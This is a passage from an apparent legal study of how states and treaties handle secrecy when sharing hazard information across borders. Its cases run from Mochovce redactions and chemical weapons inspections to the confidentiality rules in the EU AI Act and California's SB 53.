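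The Court never ruled on whether commercial secrecy could justify this, because the two governments settled in September 2013, shortly before the hearings were due to begin, and Ecuador withdrew the case. According to the Court's order, the agreement created a zone along the border in which Colombia would not spray. A joint commission would check whether herbicide sprayed outside the zone drifted into Ecuador, and the zone could shrink gradually if it did not. The governments also agreed on operating limits for the spraying and on a continuing exchange of information.

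The buffer zone was more useful to Ecuador than the formula would have been. If no spray crosses the border, its composition matters much less to the people on the other side, and a joint commission can measure drift without knowing the formula. This is close to the "satisfactory solution" that states unable to share information were meant to find under the 1979 UN guidelines on shared resources. It worked because distance could reduce the harm, so a buffer zone would not help against a risk that does not diminish with distance, such as an infectious disease.

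### The American understanding on military information

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require states to report potential international health emergencies to the World Health Organization. When the United States accepted the regulations in 2006, it attached several statements of how it understood them. One concerned Article 9, which requires states to report, as far as practicable, evidence of a health risk outside their territory that could spread disease internationally. The United States declared that a report would not be practicable if it would undermine its armed forces' ability to operate effectively in pursuit of national security.

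This claim doesn't affect the separate duty to report emergencies on American territory, and in another understanding the United States insisted that states must report emergencies caused by any release, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The claim would mainly matter if, for example, American forces learned of an outbreak near a foreign base and reporting it would reveal their presence or their intelligence sources.

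The US understanding on the International Health Regulations leaves it largely to the United States to judge when to withhold a report on national security grounds. It doesn't require a partial report, although WHO could often use the location and symptoms of an outbreak without knowing who had observed it. Iran objected, but the regulations gave it no practical way to have the understanding reviewed. Other governments can plan for the limit because the United States stated it in advance, but they can't tell when it has withheld a report. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, so the understanding may now matter more as a precedent than as a rule in use.

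### The Mochovce reactors

Slovakia's nuclear regulator is the best source for how a government defends individual redactions, because an Austrian campaign group, GLOBAL 2000, spent years challenging them. The Slovak authorities first approved units 3 and 4 of the Mochovce power plant in 1986. Construction stopped for about two decades. In 2008 the authorities let it resume, and they did an environmental impact assessment only afterwards.

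GLOBAL 2000, Greenpeace Slovakia and the Slovak group Via Iuris complained to the Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee in 2013 about access to nuclear documents. According to *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych 2026), the committee found in June 2017 that the Slovak regulator's directive on sensitive information had broken the convention by declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential, with no possibility of release. Slovak law also told officials to consider the public interest in withholding information, whereas the convention requires them to consider the public interest in disclosing it. The committee objected to withholding information by category, and its objection would have applied even if every document in a category had been dangerous to publish.

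GLOBAL 2000 tried again ten weeks later, asking for the unredacted text of eight passages. According to the Regional Court in Bratislava's *Judgment* (2023), the regulator released tables of the radioactive waste that the reactors would produce during operation and decommissioning, and some of the text on industrial wastewater. It withheld passages on fire-water pumps, control systems and the equipment for cooling the reactor in a severe accident, as well as the radioactivity of the fission products in the core.

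The regulator argued that each item could help an attacker. It said the location of a pump would help an attacker plan a route, and knowing which systems mattered most in an accident would help them choose what to destroy. Its decision on GLOBAL 2000's appeal ran to 122 pages. GLOBAL 2000 replied that the regulator had repeated the same reasoning for every item and had not really weighed the public interest. The court dismissed the case in 2023, finding that the regulator had explained for each item how someone could misuse it and what might follow.

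The security argument is strong for the positions of pumps and cables. It is less convincing for the equipment labels in the system that monitors wastewater for acidity, ammonia and nitrates, which the regulator also withheld. The amount of fission products in the reactor is the hardest case because it limits what an accident could release. A neighbour preparing for an accident therefore wants the same figure that the regulator thought would help a terrorist choose tactics. A range, or an estimate of the worst possible release, might have served the neighbour without revealing much more.

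The court also held that the information was operational and therefore not environmental. Its list of non-environmental information included the labels and locations of equipment and the systems' parameters and earthquake resistance, but did not expressly mention fission products. This second ground resembles the majority's reasoning in the MOX plant case and is the weaker part of the judgment. Whether a reactor's emergency cooling would survive an earthquake seems highly relevant to the surrounding environment, even if there are good reasons not to publish the details.

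The court quoted a UN guide to the Aarhus Convention from 2000, which said that states may "categorically exclude certain information from disclosure". By the time of the ruling, UNECE had updated the guide in *The Aarhus Convention* (2014) to reflect the Compliance Committee's work, and the committee's 2017 finding against Slovakia is difficult to reconcile with the older passage. No edition of the guide was binding, but a national court that chooses between international sources in this way can uphold a practice very close to the one the committee criticised.

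The Nuclear Regulatory Authority of the Slovak Republic revised its rules in its *Directive on Identification and Removal of Sensitive Information from Documents* (2020), which requires officials to consider each request for information individually and to interpret restrictions narrowly. They must release data on emissions and on the amount and composition of radioactive waste. However, the directive still lists many "typical" secrets, including the amounts of radioactive materials and chemicals on the site, the results of risk analyses, and even congratulations in company publications that might identify an employee.

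The Slovak list includes the results of risk analyses, which show how probable an accident is. An affected state could argue that these results are part of the minimum it is owed under Article 14 of the ILC Articles. An official who followed the list could therefore withhold one of the main things a neighbour needs. The directive governs what the public and the parties to licensing proceedings receive, so it does not prevent the regulator from telling another government more.

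The directive also warns that an attacker can combine facts that look harmless by themselves. Intelligence services make the same argument, and it is often true. But it could justify withholding anything, because any fact might be the one an attacker lacks. The directive's own test for secrecy, that publication must make a clear and significant contribution to an attack, would limit this if officials applied it strictly.

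Austria's government had other ways of getting information. *Answers to Questions on National Report of the Slovak Republic* (2017), which the Nuclear Regulatory Authority of the Slovak Republic prepared under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, includes a question from Austria about Slovakia's own finding that its law covered almost 60 percent of a set of European safety standards. In a letter that GLOBAL 2000 later published, the authority wrote that it had told Austrian officials at a bilateral meeting in June 2022 about checks on welds and corrosion. These exchanges show that Slovakia did not treat its security rules as a reason to tell Austria nothing, but they do not establish whether Austrian officials ever saw the redacted passages.

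### What the Aarhus committee has decided about secrecy

The Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee has the fullest body of decisions on secrecy claims. It has seen many more refusals to release information than any court that hears disputes between states, because members of the public can complain to it directly. The meeting of the parties then decides whether to endorse its findings. Schneider and Andrusevych's collection covers findings from 2004 to 2025 but omits those that only repeat earlier interpretations, so it shows the committee's views on secrecy but not how often authorities abuse it.

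The committee does not accept harm alone as a reason to refuse disclosure. In a case about European Investment Bank funding for a power station in Albania, it held that authorities must disclose information if the public interest is significant and the harm to the protected interest is relatively small. It also held that a document does not become confidential just because a third party has not agreed to its release. Ukraine had accepted a clause prohibiting disclosure of an agreement's terms, but the committee held that the clause did not affect Ukraine's duties under the convention, whose list of exceptions is exhaustive.

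State-owned companies get less protection when they claim commercial secrecy. In a Hungarian case the Aarhus committee limited the exception for companies that count as public authorities. It later accepted, in a case about plans for a Romanian nuclear plant, that public bodies can have legitimate economic interests. In that case it allowed the minutes of meetings about possible sites to stay confidential, but not all the studies behind the choice of site. If the Aarhus rules had governed Ireland's request, the United Kingdom, which owned the operator of the MOX plant, would have had to rely on this narrower exception.

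The committee also considered intellectual property, the exception that makes Article 14 of the ILC Articles so broad. Romania had exempted environmental impact studies from disclosure as a general rule. The committee answered that authors write these studies for a public procedure, so copyright can't justify a general exemption. Authorities may withhold parts of a study, but disclosure of the whole study should be the rule. The same reasoning fits Article 14, since states of origin commission assessments to inform the affected state.

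Authorities must examine documents one at a time and provide the documents themselves. In a Dutch case, the committee rejected the practice of extracting the environmental information from a document and sending only that. This requirement goes well beyond Article 14, under which a state of origin can argue that a general description is enough. A redacted original is usually better than a summary because the reader can see where information has been removed, whereas a summary can omit an awkward fact without the reader knowing.

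The committee gives more weight to the reasons for a refusal than the ICJ did in Djibouti's case against France. In a Norwegian case it found that reasons given very late are inadequate, because the applicant needs them to challenge the refusal. It also found that Spain could not treat a failure to answer as consent. A neighbouring government also needs reasons early so that it can challenge a refusal.

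The committee has accepted some refusals to disclose information. When Scottish authorities planned a road around Aberdeen, they removed the locations of endangered freshwater pearl mussels from the documents. The committee allowed this because publication might have put the breeding sites at risk. The danger was easy to understand, and the authorities removed no more than was necessary. National security claims are harder to assess in this way, and in the Slovak case the committee avoided deciding whether any particular passage would help an attacker.

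All these rules protect people and organisations, so an affected state can't simply claim the same rights for itself. Publishing information is riskier than sending it confidentially to one government, so a state could reasonably tell its neighbour more than the Aarhus rules would require it to tell the public. A state would find it hard to justify telling a neighbouring government less than it must tell that government's citizens.

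Governments can also use the Aarhus procedure by asking the committee to examine another party's compliance. Lithuania did this over Astravyets, on behalf of its own public. But the procedure depends on the other state staying in the convention. In October 2021 the parties decided to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges because of its treatment of an anti-nuclear group, and Belarus withdrew from the convention the following year.

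## Ways to share secret information with another state

A government may tell its neighbour something it would never publish, as long as it can control what happens to the information afterwards. Several treaties contain procedures for this. In the simplest, a state hands over part of a document, or shows all of it to someone both governments trust. The most elaborate, under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, lets foreign inspectors enter a secret site while the host covers anything unrelated to chemical weapons.

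### Redaction with reasons

Redaction works best when each cut is explained, as in PA's report on the MOX plant, because the neighbouring state can then ask for the same fact in a less sensitive form. Its main weakness is that whoever makes the cuts usually has an interest in the result. Two treaties address this by giving someone else the final decision.

*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. Before a country first imports one, such as a new seed, for release into the environment, it must receive a file that includes a risk assessment. Under Article 21, the exporter can mark information in the file as confidential but must justify the marking if the importing country asks. The importing country can reject the marking, but before disclosing anything it must tell the exporter,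 give reasons on request and offer an internal review.

The recipient therefore reads everything before deciding what is secret, the reverse of the position under the ILC Articles. This works because the exporter wants permission to sell. A state that builds a pesticide plant near a border doesn't need its neighbour's permission, so it has no similar reason to send the full file.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neutral officials decide which confidential information to cut from an inspection report. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, can send inspectors to a site where one member suspects another of a violation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the rules for this "challenge inspection". The inspected state receives a draft of the report within 20 days and can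 propose cutting confidential information that is unrelated to chemical weapons. OPCW staff must make these cuts wherever possible, but at their own discretion. They also have the inspectors' findings, so they can tell whether a cut would hide something relevant.

Even a neutral editor can't always explain a redaction without revealing sensitive information. If a ministry writes that it removed a paragraph because it shows when the guards change, an attacker learns that the change of guard is a good time to attack. A vaguer reason, such as "physical security", avoids this but gives the neighbouring state little to challenge.

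### A neutral expert who reads everything

A court can have one judge read secret papers in private, but the neighbour of a hazardous plant usually needs technical advice more than a legal ruling. Under the Industrial Accidents Convention, two states that disagree about whether an accident could affect the neighbour may put the question to an inquiry commission. They choose its three members much as they would for a fact-finding commission under the ILC Articles, except that the members are scientific or technical experts. The annex in UNECE's *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (1992) requires both states to help the commission with all means at their disposal, and requires states and experts to protect any information they receive in confidence. The commission gives both governments an opinion on the risk, including any dissent, so the neighbour can get an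 answer to its main question without its officials seeing the operator's documents.

A state can delay the commission by refusing to appoint an expert. If it does, and every other step takes the maximum time allowed, the commission takes about six months to form and then has up to four months to give its opinion.

The Espoo Convention has a nearly identical procedure. Romania used it in 2004 against a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta. In July 2006 the commission found that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The case shows that such a commission can reach a finding against the state of origin, although the dispute was not about secrecy. The inquiry took nearly two years, and by then Ukraine had already dredged part of the canal.

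Ireland and the United Kingdom eventually did something similar at Sellafield. The Irish government commissioned a team of international experts to assess the site's risks, and the British authorities cooperated. In 2012 Ireland published an overview of the results, which concluded that an accident there would have no observable health effects in Ireland. Neither of Ireland's legal cases had answered the question of health effects, which mattered most to the Irish public.

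The main weakness of using a neutral expert is that the state may refuse access to the secret information. Nothing in the Industrial Accidents Convention overrides national secrecy laws, so a government could argue that it may withhold documents even from the commission. The convention also excludes military installations, so the experts would never deal with the secrets that are hardest to share. If the expert may report only a conclusion, the neighbouring state has to trust it. In the OSPAR case, Ireland's lawyers could not report even a conclusion to their client.

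### A recipient that has to keep the secret

Article 22(2) of the Industrial Accidents Convention requires a state that receives protected information to keep it confidential, follow the sender's conditions and use it only for the purpose for which it was sent. If the government hosting the pesticide plant told its neighbour the quantities of chemicals stored there under this rule, the neighbour could use the figures to plan evacuations but could not pass them to its own chemical companies.

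The Cartagena Protocol requires an importing country to protect a foreign exporter's confidential information at least as well as it protects that of domestic producers. The importing country may not use the information commercially without the exporter's written consent. If the exporter withdraws its application, the importing country must still keep the exporter's commercial information confidential, including items whose confidentiality the two sides dispute.

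The sender still decides whether to share anything, so these rules matter most alongside a remaining duty to share, such as the duty in Article 14 of the ILC Articles to provide "as much information as possible". If a neighbour offers to sign a confidentiality agreement, the state of origin can no longer argue that sending a document means publishing it, so that duty should then cover more information.

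A confidentiality agreement helps much less when the neighbour is the threat. A hostile government that learns where a munitions depot is vulnerable can keep the information confidential and still use it in a war. Misuse is also hard to prove, because the sender would have to show that a rival's new process or a change in military plans came from one particular file.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to protect the people at risk. A health ministry that knows which gas might escape, but may not name it, can't easily explain to residents why they should keep their windows shut or to hospitals why they should stock an antidote. The promise of confidentiality may also conflict with the recipient state's own law, because a court might order it to publish the document under a freedom of information statute. Governments can deal with both problems by agreeing in advance which facts the recipient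 may make public.

### Facts that may never be confidential

Four environmental treaties settle part of this in advance by naming information that no party may treat as confidential.

| Treaty | What can never be confidential | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 21(6) | Name and address of whoever submits the file; a general description of the organism; a summary of the risk assessment; emergency methods and plans | Only a summary and a general description |
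| Rotterdam Convention, Article 14(3) | A chemical's identity, properties and uses; the reasons for banning or restricting it; the nature of the risk and safety advice; summary results of toxicity tests; the expiry date | Only summaries of the tests |
| Stockholm Convention, Article 9(5) | Information on the health and safety of humans and the environment | Only for the purposes of the convention |
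| Minamata Convention, Article 17(5) | The same | The same |

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires exporters of certain dangerous chemicals to get the importing country's consent. Its list of information that cannot be treated as confidential includes everything a government must report when it bans a chemical (FCDO, 2004). That report must include estimates, where available, of how much of the chemical the country produces, imports, exports and uses. Companies often consider such figures sensitive, although a national total reveals less than one factory's output.

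The Stockholm Convention covers toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and the Minamata Convention covers mercury. Article 9(5) of the Stockholm Convention, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), has a single sentence on health and safety instead of a list. The United Nations text of the Minamata Convention repeats it almost word for word. A single sentence is harder to evade by leaving an item out, but it gives a government more room to argue that a particular document is not about health and safety.

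All four provisions protect access to information about what the substance or organism can do to people and the environment, how to handle it safely and, in the Cartagena list, what to do in an emergency. None of them makes a manufacturing process public. People at risk need the hazard information most, and it is usually the least useful to a competitor.

Toxicity tests are the exception because they are expensive and a rival could use the full data to get its own product approved. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property therefore requires governments to protect unpublished test data that companies submit to get new drugs and agricultural chemicals approved, although it allows disclosure when necessary to protect the public. Under the Rotterdam compromise, only the summary results are always open, which gives an importing country most of what it needs. The Stockholm and Minamata conventions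 could adopt a broader rule because governments were trying to phase out most of the products the conventions covered, so companies had less business to protect.

A list like this takes the decision about what is secret away from the state of origin. A government bound by the Cartagena list could not treat the summary of a risk assessment as a trade secret, even if its domestic law allowed it. Slovakia's directive on nuclear documents includes the results of risk analyses among its typical secrets, so it would be incompatible with an equivalent rule for reactors.

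The lists have limits, though. Declaring a fact non-confidential doesn't oblige anyone to send it, so each list is only as useful as the duty to exchange information that comes with it. The Stockholm Convention's duty covers ways to reduce the pollutants and alternatives to them, and a state only has to "facilitate or undertake" the exchange. Whoever writes a summary can make it uninformative. The treaties also deal mostly with commercial products. The Rotterdam Convention excludes chemical weapons and radioactive materials, so it gives little evidence of whether states would accept such a list for a defence laboratory.

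The Industrial Accidents Convention shows how a list could work for a plant near a border. Its Annex VIII describes what the public should receive: a simple explanation of the activity and its risks, the names or danger classes of the substances, the possible accidents and their effects, how the authorities will warn people, and what people should do. An operator could supply all this without revealing its process. But the convention's secrecy clause overrides the annex. Adding a sentence that forbids the parties to treat these items as confidential would make the annex a real minimum.

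### Managed access, step by step

Under managed access, inspectors work within agreed limits that let them check a fact without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure, which covers military as well as civilian sites. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member can request a challenge inspection at any facility on another member's territory, declared or undeclared. The inspected state may not refuse, but the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

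The requesting state must describe its concern, specify the provisions it thinks the other state has violated, and provide the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW sends a team that includes no nationals of either state. The other state then has limited time to prepare.

| Time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host which site the team will inspect |
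| By 12 hours | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes a wider one |
| By 36 hours | The host brings the team to the boundary, where it monitors exits and can take samples outside |
| By 108 hours | The host lets the team inside the requested boundary |
| After that | The team inspects for up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

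The two governments can disagree about the boundary for days, but the host must still let the inspectors in by the deadline. If the host has already declared the site, the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours.

Before the team enters, the host gives a briefing and points out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, so that the results don't reveal what else the plant makes. If a site has too many sensitive buildings to open them all, the host can let the inspectors enter a set number or percentage of their choice. In exceptional cases, the host may allow only one inspector into a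 particular area.

The host must give "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and to measures necessary for national security. It may not use these limits to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

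Managed access imposes a stronger duty than the one that remains under Article 14 of the ILC Articles when a state withholds information. Article 14 requires the state of origin to give as much as it can without revealing the secret, even if the neighbour learns nothing from it. Under managed access, what the host must offer depends on the other state's concern, and a host that hides one piece of evidence must look for another. A similar rule for the pesticide plant would let the neighbour's experts measure the gas tanks and test the alarms while the operator kept its reaction temperatures secret.

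The requesting state can ask to send an observer, who may advise the inspectors but sees only what the host allows. The final report summarises the findings and assesses how far the host cooperated, so a host can't stop the inspectors from reporting that it hid too much. The detailed evidence remains at the OPCW.

### Keeping the inspectors' secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets members take whatever measures they think necessary to protect secrets, provided that they still demonstrate compliance. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and its staff sign individual secrecy agreements. Under the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), officials judge how sensitive information is by the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a company or the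 OPCW, and by the advantage it could give to someone else.

If there are signs of a breach, the director-general must investigate. A special commission can consider disputes between a state and the OPCW. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that loses a trade secret can't recover the loss from it.

The best-known leaks were of internal documents, made public in 2019, that questioned the OPCW's findings about a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. An investigation for the director-general concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality obligations. The documents were about how the organisation had reached its conclusions and contained no company's trade secrets. An organisation that holds many states' secrets is also a target for those states' rivals. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities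 expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom they had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door.

The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections of chemical plants, apparently without a comparable scandal over commercial secrets, though a company that lost a secret might not want to publicize it. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escort officers both to protect a facility's confidential information and to clear up the inspectors' doubts.

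No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing will clear a guilty state, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. They have instead used a milder procedure, which requires a member to answer another member's questions within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used it to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia denied responsibility and sent questions of its own.

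Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have used national measures to limit outside scrutiny. A 1998 American law lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Without needing to claim secrecy, Syria kept out the lead expert of the OPCW team that was trying to resolve gaps in its declaration by refusing him a visa from 2021.

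### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. Inspectors would have visited some of the declared sites and could have investigated suspected violations. The draft adopted managed access, let states protect confidential information, and required strict confidentiality rules within the organisation it would have created.

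On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that further drafting could not save it. He said it would not help to catch violators, because a legitimate vaccine plant and a weapons plant use much the same equipment, and that it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". The American government worried that declarations and visits would show enemies where its defences against biological attack were weak. American drug and biotechnology companies, which had the most to lose from visits, had lobbied against routine ones. The government also feared that other members would use the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

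Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the host would control what visitors saw. They said British practice inspections in the 1990s had shown that managed access could protect commercial secrets at biological sites. They accepted that inspectors would miss some violations but thought that even a modest chance of exposure would make cheating riskier. Some also pointed out that the United States, which complained that the protocol was too weak, had itself pressed for weaker visits for years.

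The two American objections are less contradictory than they look, because an inspection can be useless for finding a weapon and still reveal a company's production strain. Nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so inspectors can learn a great deal from a test limited to listed chemicals, and the test reveals very little else. Anthrax bacteria, however, may be in a laboratory to test a vaccine. To find out, inspectors would have to look at the research itself, which is what the company or the army wants to hide. A violator could also destroy a culture in hours and grow a new one from a small vial. Managed access therefore protected secrets in both chemical and biological inspections, but it left inspectors much less to learn from the biological ones.

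Secrecy was probably not the only reason for the collapse. President George W. Bush, who had taken office in January, also rejected the Kyoto climate protocol, and his administration distrusted multilateral agreements of this kind. Negotiators still disagreed over export controls, which Iran and others wanted to loosen, and over definitions, which Russia insisted on. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The government described this work as defensive, but critics suspected it did not want to explain such projects to inspectors.

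Because the negotiators worked by consensus, they could not continue without the United States. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year. They later settled for annual meetings of experts.

### Does procedure save the duty?

The United States had raised the same two objections during the chemical weapons talks. In 1984 it proposed inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal. By 1991 its defence and intelligence agencies were worried about what foreign inspectors might see, and it backed away from the proposal. British officials had meanwhile run practice inspections at military sites and used the results to develop managed access. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) compared the draft convention's confidentiality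 rules with those of nuclear safeguards and earlier arms treaties. The United States accepted managed access and ratified the convention in 1997.

This history is good evidence that procedure matters. In 1991 the American government wanted a chemical weapons treaty but could not accept unrestricted inspections. A procedure for hiding unrelated secrets removed that obstacle.

The biological protocol shows that procedures for protecting secrets aren't enough to persuade a state to join either. Its negotiators could offer the same kind of protection as the chemical weapons treaty, with years of experience behind it, and the United States still refused, partly because it had less to gain. It had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the chemical treaty would make other states do the same. It had given up biological weapons in 1969, and the convention of 1972 already formally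 bound the other members. The protocol would have added inspections at American sites to improve the chance of catching cheats, but the United States thought that chance was close to zero.

Comparing two treaties can't show which explanation is right, because the science, the industries and the president all changed between them. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention is also a reason not to give the procedure too much credit. States may have accepted challenge inspections easily because they did not expect to face one, and the American law of 1998 suggests that Congress wanted a way to refuse one if the United States did. Routine inspections are better evidence for the procedure, because governments and companies have tolerated them at real plants for decades.

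A procedure for sharing secrets can probably make a duty to inform workable when a state wants the result but fears the disclosure. It doesn't give an unwilling state a reason to cooperate, but it makes secrecy a weaker excuse. A government that rejects a confidential reading by a neutral expert, or a visit with the sensitive equipment covered, has to explain what it still fears. An exporter under the Cartagena Protocol is willing to open its file because the importing country can keep its product out. An affected state under the ILC Articles can't stop the plant, so it would need to offer something else the state of origin wants, such as the same access to a dangerous site on the affected state's side of the border.

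## What AI disclosure laws let developers keep back

A government can tell its neighbours only what it knows, and most of what governments know about AI models comes from the companies that make them. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose how they assess and reduce the risks. None of these laws requires one government to inform another. But the EU law requires American companies that sell in Europe to report to an EU authority, so the EU already gets some of what an affected state could request under the ILC Articles. It can ask because it controls access to its market, as an importing country does under the Cartagena Protocol.

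### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and stricter ones for providers of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold it is reviewing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules.

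The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give technical documentation, including evaluation results, to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. Companies that build products on a model get enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Providers may withhold trade secrets from these companies, but Article 53 makes no such exception for the AI Office, which receives the secrets and must keep them confidential. Under Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the Office also receives reports of serious incidents and must keep them confidential.

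The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

A company that follows the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include all the evaluation results that bear on them, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only the model's best behaviour. The environmental treaties don't give affected states anything similar.

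The company may remove from this report only what the national security laws that apply to it require it to remove. Most of these companies are American, so the United States could keep a test result from Brussels by classifying it. The exception works much like Article 2(8) of the Espoo Convention, because another state's law determines what is left out and the company does not have to provide anything in its place. The Code also does not require the company to indicate where it has removed information.

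The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market, although the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. While a model is still in training, the Office may have the company's general safety framework but usually not the results for that model. If the company never sells the model in Europe and uses it only in its own research, no report is due.

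The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death. It may redact these reports only as far as other EU law requires, and must keep its records for at least five years.

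The public receives much less. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not say what they removed. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because a regulator has the full text and can compare it with the published summary.

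### Article 78 and regulators outside the EU

Under Article 78 of the Act, the authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code, and public and national security interests when handling the information they receive. They may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk or exercise their powers. Recital 167 extends the same respect for confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act.

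In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that the Act's treatment of trade secrets favours companies, because the regulator has to meet the "strictly necessary" test while a company can often delay matters just by asserting that something is a trade secret. The Act does not provide a procedure for settling the disagreement. Gauci contrasts it with a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company that had cited trade secrets when a consumer asked how it had reached an automated decision. The Court held that a data protection authority or a court, not the company, has to weigh such a claim case by case.

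Gauci's criticism is weaker for general-purpose models than for the rest of the Act. Article 53 expressly covers trade secrets, so a provider that refused the AI Office on that ground alone would have a weak case. It could still argue that a request went further than necessary, and Gauci is right that the Act sets no procedure for deciding this. He proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a claim and then letting the regulator see the material in a secure setting. A similar deadline would be just as useful between states. The British government took five months to refuse Ireland's request for the MOX plant report.

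Article 78(5) also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If an American company's model worried the Brazilian government and the US government refused to discuss it, the Commission could share the evaluation results from the company's report, provided Brazil had such an arrangement. But the Act doesn't require the exchange, and the EU would have to weigh Brazil's interest against its relations with the United States and with companies, which might become less candid if their reports were shared abroad.

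### Uses that fall outside the rules

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that this contradicts EU case law. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covers only what states do themselves, not duties they impose on private firms. The Act's exclusion, by contrast, applies regardless of who carries out the activity.

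She nevertheless expects the exclusion to have a limited effect, because security agencies depend on commercial developers and few companies will want to build a separate system for them. That is fairly convincing for frontier models. Training one costs so much that a company will normally sell it to the public as well, and a model on general sale stays within the Act even if an army also uses it. But if a company adapts a version solely for an intelligence service, the exclusion would probably cover the system built on that version. European regulators might then never see its test results, although it could be more dangerous than the public version. The drafters of the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents likewise left weapons out of the duty to notify.

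The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is closer to the duty between states that the ILC Articles describe. Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it conducts them in line with international law. Another paragraph of Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention.

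The "related to" test is much easier to satisfy than the "vital" test in Article 14. The exception also removes whole activities from the convention, not just particular information. A government that evaluated a model for its usefulness in cyberattacks could treat the evaluation as outside the convention, with no duty to tell the other parties about it. The wording is objective, so another party could dispute that the activity was related to security, but the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

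### Redaction in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

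Developers may redact these publications where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public can therefore learn what kind of information is missing, as readers of PA's report on the MOX plant could.

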